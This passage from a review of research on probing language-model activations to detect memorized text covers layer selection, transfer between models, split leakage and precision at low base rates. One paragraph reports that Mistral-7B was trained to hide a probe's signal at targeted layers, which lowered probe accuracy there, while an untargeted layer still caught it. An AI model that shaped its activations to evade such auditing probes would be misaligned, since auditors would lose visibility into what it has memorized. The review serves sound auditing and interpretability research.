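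The method also uses separate directions for reading the activations (probe directions) and for changing them (steering directions). Recognising a state depends on how the activations are distributed, while changing the output depends on how later layers respond. Recomputing both directions on resampled training data gave an average cosine similarity of 0.999 for the probe directions and 0.943 for the steering directions.

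Eichin and colleagues found that training changed the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, more than any other group of weights, so a ranking by influence on memorization favoured the embeddings. When they removed the top-ranked weights, both the model's general predictions and its recitation of memorized text broke down. They had to exclude the embeddings to find weights that mattered mainly for recitation.

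Depth also matters to auditors. When Rupa and Andy trained Mistral-7B to hide the probe's signal at five depths, corrected accuracy at those depths fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714. A probe at another depth, which the training had not targeted, still reached 0.881. An auditor who had chosen in advance to probe only one of the five depths could have missed most of the remaining signal.

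### Choosing a layer

The best of many layers can score well by luck, as with the membership probes on MIMIR. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this effect with probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled training labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, about the same as guessing. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one of them. A weak membership signal could easily be smaller than this effect.

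Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this problem, but that data needs good controls too, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues' validation texts lacked because of their date gap. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Divide the passages into training, selection and test groups, and keep all versions and near-copies of a passage in the same group.
2. Train a probe at every depth, and score it on the selection passages by its lead over matched controls.
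3. Rule out early depths where an untrained copy of the model does about as well, and late depths where the loss alone does.
4. Choose a depth from a range of neighbouring layers that all do well, since an isolated peak may be luck.
5. Fix the layer, the probe's weights and the cut-off, then run the test passages once.

If there are too few passages for three groups, the experimenter can set aside one passage at a time and choose the layer using only the others. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, which shows how much the choice depends on particular passages. An experimenter who wants to stop recitation should choose the layer for the intervention separately, using the selection passages to compare how much intervening at each layer suppresses recitation and how much it harms other predictions.

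## Transfer to other text, other models and natural rates

Researchers use "transfer" for three results. The first is that a method works again when repeated on another model, with new labels and a newly fitted probe. The second is that a probe with fixed weights works on another model. The third is that a probe with fixed weights works on new text in the model whose activations it was trained on. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, and most of the studies described so far tested only one or two.

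| Study | Recipe repeated on other models | Fixed probe moved to another model | Fixed probe tried on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slonski | No, Pythia 1B only | No | Memorized and novel samples from the same genres |
| Rupa and Andy | Six models, three architectures | No | Left-out passages, mostly licences and boilerplate |
| Zhang, Shang and Li | Yes, AUCs for two models | No | Split not described |
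| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Several, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | Only from a fine-tuned copy to its original | From Wikipedia events to arXiv abstracts and back |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | Pythia and GPT-Neo | No | Random held-out texts from the same benchmark |

The most common success is training a new probe on another model with the same method. This makes it unlikely that the signal is a quirk of one model, but an auditor still has to find memorized passages and controls for every new model. Rupa and Andy also test their probes on new text. On GPT-2 Medium, the probes did better than the paraphrase control on held-out passages from each of the four kinds of content in the pool. The pool has only seven passages, so at least one kind has a single passage, and the probe tested on it had trained entirely on other kinds of content. That result is encouraging, but a single passage can't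 show much. Zhang, Shang and Li caution that the stability of their probe under resampling does not establish transfer across domains.

### Why a fitted probe stays with its model

Each weight in a probe applies to one position in the list of activations, and nothing in training makes a given position, such as the 700th, stand for the same thing in different models. The residual stream has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 2,048 in Pythia 1B, so a probe from one can't run on the other. A probe from Pythia 1B would run without an error message on Pythia 1.4B, which also has 2,048, but its output would be close to arbitrary.

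Swapping two positions of the residual stream in every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it leaves a model's output unchanged, so training doesn't favor one order over another. The probe in the earlier example had the weights (1, −0.5, 2) and the offset −1, and it gave a token with the activations (2, −1, 0.5) a probability of 0.92. If another model stored the same three values in the order (0.5, 2, −1), the weighted sum would be 0.5 − 1 − 2 = −2.5, the offset would lower it to −3.5, and the probe would return 0.03. Real models differ in more than the order, since each can spread a property over many positions in a different way.

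A fine-tuned copy avoids this problem because it starts from the original's weights and has nearly the same coordinates after two light updates. For separately trained models, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a linear map that translates one model's residual stream into the other's. With this map, a probe trained on a deduplicated version of Pythia-70M was about as accurate on the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model itself, averaged over eight classification datasets.

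A memorization probe may be harder to translate from one model to another than a probe for an ordinary property of text. The subject of a review is the same for both models, but they have often memorized different passages. Pythia 1B, for example, had memorized only about half of the sequences that Pythia 12B had. Recited text is also rare, so a map between the models' activations that was fitted to ordinary text could reproduce most of the residual stream accurately and still lose the direction that the probe uses. A test of the translated probe would need memorization labels from the second model.

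### Features that keep their meaning

A classifier can avoid the problem of coordinates by not reading raw activations. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) forecast which passages a model will memorize during fine-tuning. To get labels, they fine-tuned a model once on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model then reproduced 50 of its tokens exactly when given the 50 before them. They left out sequences that the model could complete before fine-tuning.

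Their classifier, a collection of small decision trees, receives six numbers for each sequence, all of which they compute before fine-tuning:

1. a measure of how far the program zlib can compress the text;
2. the perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token;
3. the variance of the loss across tokens;
4. the size of the loss gradient;
5. the drop in loss after one training step on that sequence alone; and
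6. the same drop as a share of the starting loss.

If one step lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the fifth feature is 0.5 and the sixth is 25%.

This classifier forecasts memorization rather than detecting recitation, so its scores are not comparable with a probe's, but it shows how well a fixed classifier can transfer. For Pythia 1.4B, Borkar and colleagues trained it on one of six domains and tested it on the others. On five of the domains, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.998 and averaged 0.961, compared with 0.977 for classifiers tested on the domain they were trained on. On the sixth, a collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat, classifiers trained on other domains reached only 0.765 to 0.849. The average transfer AUC was lower for the other two models, at 0.916 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.876 for Llama-3.2-1B.

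They also transferred the classifier between model families. They kept its decision rules but computed its features with the new model, then scored its predictions against what that model had memorized. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six domains.

| Trained on | Tested on Pythia | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.978 | 0.934 | 0.906 |
| Qwen | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.891 |
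| Llama | 0.943 | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Changing the model family lowers the average AUC from 0.964 to 0.924. The drop is small because the features measure the same things in every model. For example, low perplexity means that a model predicts the text well, whatever the model's width or the order of its units. The match isn't perfect because models split text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. The loss-based features transferred best, with an AUC of 0.924 across families and 0.942 within them. Compressibility can be computed without a model, but it was a weak predictor everywhere, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.72.

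Classifiers transferred better from a larger model to a smaller one than the reverse. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5 0.5B predicted what the 14B model memorized with an AUC of 0.965 on general web text, 0.909 on code and 0.734 on WildChat. A classifier trained on the 14B model predicted what the 0.5B model memorized with AUCs of 0.999, 0.971 and 0.827. The larger model had memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smaller one had, along with many others, so its labels cover a wider range of cases. Having more examples does not explain the difference, because the AUC on code fell only from 0.970 to 0.967 when Borkar and colleagues cut the 14B model's memorized sequences down to the smaller model's number.

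Ease of prediction, a nuisance in the probe studies, is explicitly one of the predictors here, but it isn't enough on its own. On mathematical web pages with Pythia 1.4B, the 1% of sequences with the highest scores contained 73.5% of those the model went on to memorize, while ranking by perplexity alone found 39.1%.

Some of the "memorized" sequences may still be templates that the model learned from other sequences. Among mathematical pages that were equally easy for the base model to learn, the memorized ones shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. A model might have completed some of the memorized sequences without training on them, so the transfer results probably concern predictable templates as well as individual texts.

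### Probes and classifiers that see only the words

Activations could still be the better input for detecting recitation as it happens. Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, trained probes to detect when a language model reproduces memorized training data and compared them with text classifiers. The probes generalized better in a wide range of tests and needed fewer training examples and fewer weights. Patel and Wang then built a filter that uses rejection sampling, which discards an unwanted completion and draws another.

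Comparing a probe with a text classifier is useful because the classifier sees only the words. If one model can recite a speech and another can't, the classifier must give the speech the same label for both, while a probe on each model can give different labels. However, beating a text classifier on new text does not prove that a probe detects recitation. Activations also carry more detailed information about genre and subject than a small text classifier can capture, and that information may generalize better. As with membership probes, running the same test on a blind model would help separate these explanations.

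Results from hallucination detection, a related problem, are a reason for caution about transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tests classifiers that use activations to predict whether a model's answer is made up. Outside their training distribution, both linear probes and more elaborate detectors did little better than guessing, even when transferred only between question-answering tasks with a similar structure. Memorization may leave a more consistent trace in activations than made-up answers do, but a high score on held-out examples from the training distribution wouldn't show that.

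### What a random split leaves in the test

In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) use a model's activations to predict whether it is about to reproduce a copyrighted book. They give the model an excerpt, average the last layer's activations over the excerpt's tokens, and pass the average to a small neural network before the model writes anything. To label the excerpts, they let the model continue each one and compare the result with the book using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest shared series of words. They label the highest-scoring excerpts as leaks and the lowest-scoring as safe, and leave the rest out of both training and testing.

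The table gives accuracy for three of the models. The columns show how much of the data was taken from each end of the ranking.

| Model | Top and bottom 10% | Top and bottom 20% | Top and bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Accuracy falls as the test includes less extreme cases, and even the last column omits the middle 40% of excerpts. A deployed filter would have to classify those too, so its accuracy would probably be lower than any figure in the table.

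The split between training and test data is a larger problem. Zhang, Su and colleagues take excerpts from 20 listed titles, mostly well-known novels, and divide the excerpts at random. The list includes both *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the British and American editions of the same book, so a test excerpt from one edition can have an almost identical excerpt from the other in the training set.

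Even without the double edition, every novel has excerpts in both the training and test sets. If a model reproduced 90% of the excerpts from five of the novels and 10% of those from the other fifteen, a classifier that identified only which novel an excerpt came from would be right 90% of the time. It would be useless on a book outside its training data. Repeating the random split can't reveal this problem, because every split mixes the novels in the same way. The researchers rely on such repeats when they argue that their consistent 100% accuracy is not overfitting.

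One of their comparisons fits this explanation. On Llama-3.1-70B, with the top and bottom 20%, accuracy was 94.6% with activations averaged over the excerpt and 66.8% with only the last token's activations. The average probably carries more information about the excerpt's characters and setting, which would help identify the book. The result also fits the researchers' own account, that the signs of a leak are spread through the excerpt. Holding out whole novels would help decide between the two explanations.

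Zhang, Su and colleagues collected excerpts from books published in 2025, after the training data of Llama-3.1-70B ended. The model's continuations had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.11, and none scored above 0.20, so there were no leaks to detect. The researchers conclude that they can't form two training classes from these books. The books would still be a good test of the existing classifier, because any excerpt it flagged would be a false alarm, but the paper reports only the ROUGE-L scores.

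### Keeping related text together

Token-level probes are especially prone to this kind of leakage. Slonski's labelled tokens come in runs of at least ten. With a random 80/20 split of individual tokens into training and test sets, a test token from a run of ten would have on average 7.2 of its nine neighbours in the training set. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the probe could recognise the passage. Slonski does not say whether the split kept each run together.

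The rule for splitting determines what a good score can support.

| What the experimenter keeps on one side | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing, tokens go to either side | Labelling other tokens of familiar passages |
| Each passage | Labelling new excerpts from familiar sources |
| Each group of near-copies | The same, without help from copies |
| Each book, website or author | Labelling text from new sources |
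| Each domain | Labelling new kinds of text |

To find near-copies, Borkar and colleagues break each sequence into overlapping five-token pieces. They estimate the Jaccard similarity of two sequences, which is the number of distinct pieces found in both divided by the number found in either. Two sequences with a similarity of 0.8 or more count as duplicates.

That threshold is strict. A sequence of 128 tokens has 124 pieces, and changing one token in the middle alters five of them. If two copies differ in two widely separated tokens, they share 114 of 134 distinct pieces, a similarity of 0.85. With three such differences, they share 109 of 139, or 0.78, and count as unrelated. Two sequences from the same text also count as unrelated if one starts 20 tokens later than the other, because they share only 104 of 144 pieces, or 0.72. For a probe, a lower threshold would be safer, as would keeping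 chains of similar passages together, so that if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go to the same side of the split.

Duplicates do not inflate every classifier's score. On WildChat with Pythia 1.4B, a classifier using only the loss features had an AUC of 0.791 with duplicates left in and 0.865 with duplicates removed. A few summary numbers probably can't identify a passage, but the 2,048 activations in Pythia 1B's residual stream easily can. When Borkar and colleagues added the number of copies as a feature, the full classifier's AUC on WildChat was 0.972, compared with 0.900 for the version without duplicates. Most of that gain is legitimate because repeated text is more likely to be memorized.

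### Tests that the Hubble models allow

Even with good splits, it is hard to find controls that differ from the memorized passages only in whether the model trained on them. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models that provide such controls. The standard model in each pair trained on ordinary web text. The perturbed model trained in the same way, but with book passages, biographies, conversations and benchmark questions planted in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these counts for the smaller collections. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched planted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The models in the main pairs have one or eight billion weights.

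The texts with zero copies serve as controls. They come from the same collections as the planted texts and differ from them only by chance, so a probe can't tell the two groups apart by recognising a date or a source.

As a second control, an experimenter could fit a new probe to the standard model's activations, using the same labels. The standard model has not trained on the planted texts, so any above-chance performance must come from the texts themselves. Rupa and Andy had this comparison only for their toy networks.

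The standard model would also be a good reference for Zhang, Shang and Li's token scores. Unlike an earlier checkpoint, it is about as capable as its partner and has not trained on the planted texts. A probe could then train on labels from those scores.

To test transfer between domains, the experimenter could train a probe on book passages with 64 copies each and test it on biographies with 64 copies each. A difference in the number of copies could not then explain a drop in accuracy. Hubble also includes six models that were given the planted texts during only part of their training. Probes fitted to each of them would show whether the signal fades when a passage last appeared long before training ended.

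Even with random assignment, the number of copies only labels exposure, so a study of recitation also needs an extraction test. Among passages with 16 copies, those the model can recite will tend to be easier, so comparing them with the rest would bring back the problem of predictability. It would be cleaner to compare all passages that have 16 copies with all those that have none, and to report separately how many the model can recite.

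### Precision at natural rates

Most of the studies test probes on roughly equal numbers of memorized and novel examples. In real collections, memorized text is much rarer. For Pythia 1.4B, Borkar and colleagues found that fine-tuning led to memorization of 4.6% of the Enron e-mails but only 0.015% of sequences from FineWeb, a collection of general web pages. The rate determines the probe's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. If r is the share of passages that are memorized, s the share of those that the probe detects, and f the share of novel passages that it wrongly flags, then

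precision = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r)).

The table applies this to a probe that detects 99% of memorized passages and wrongly flags 1% of novel ones.

| Share memorized | Memorized per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 4.6% | 46,000 | 45,540 | 9,540 | 83% |
| 0.015% | 150 | About 149 | About 9,999 | 1.5% |

Every row uses the same probe. At the lowest memorization rate, 98 or 99 of every 100 alarms are false because novel passages outnumber memorized ones by thousands to one. For half the alarms to be correct at that rate, the probe could flag at most about one novel passage in 6,700.

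A classifier with a high AUC can still have low precision when memorized sequences are rare. On FineWeb, the forecasting classifier had an average AUC of 0.997. When Borkar and colleagues applied it to a million new sequences, the 1,000 with the highest scores included 62% of the memorized ones, but only 5.7% of those 1,000 were memorized. The ranking is still useful to someone who has time to inspect 1,000 sequences, but a high score would be a poor basis for accusing a developer of copying any particular sequence.

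A detector's precision can also rise because memorized text has become more common, even if the detector is no better at recognizing it. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of FineWeb sequences memorized grew by a factor of about 6.8 for each tenfold increase in model size. Precision among the top 1% of sequences grew almost as fast, although the AUC was between 0.99 and 1.0 at every size.

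False alarms accumulate when a probe labels single tokens. If it wrongly flags 1% of novel tokens and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in 39% of novel 50-token passages (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real errors cluster, so the share would probably be lower, but flagging a passage because of one token is still risky. Requiring several flagged tokens reduces false alarms but misses some short recitations, such as a phone number.

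When memorization is rare, a probe needs a very low false-alarm rate, which a small test set can't confirm. If a probe makes no mistakes on n independent novel passages, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 6,700 would take about 20,000 novel passages without an error. Rupa and Andy's largest pool has 30 controls, so even with no errors the limit would be about 10%.

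How much precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. In a filter like Patel and Wang's, a false alarm leads to one more completion. Someone searching a large collection for text that a model can recite could run the probe first, then run an extraction test only on the passages it flags. At the 0.015% rate, that would take about 10,000 extraction tests instead of a million, and the tests would remove most of the false alarms.
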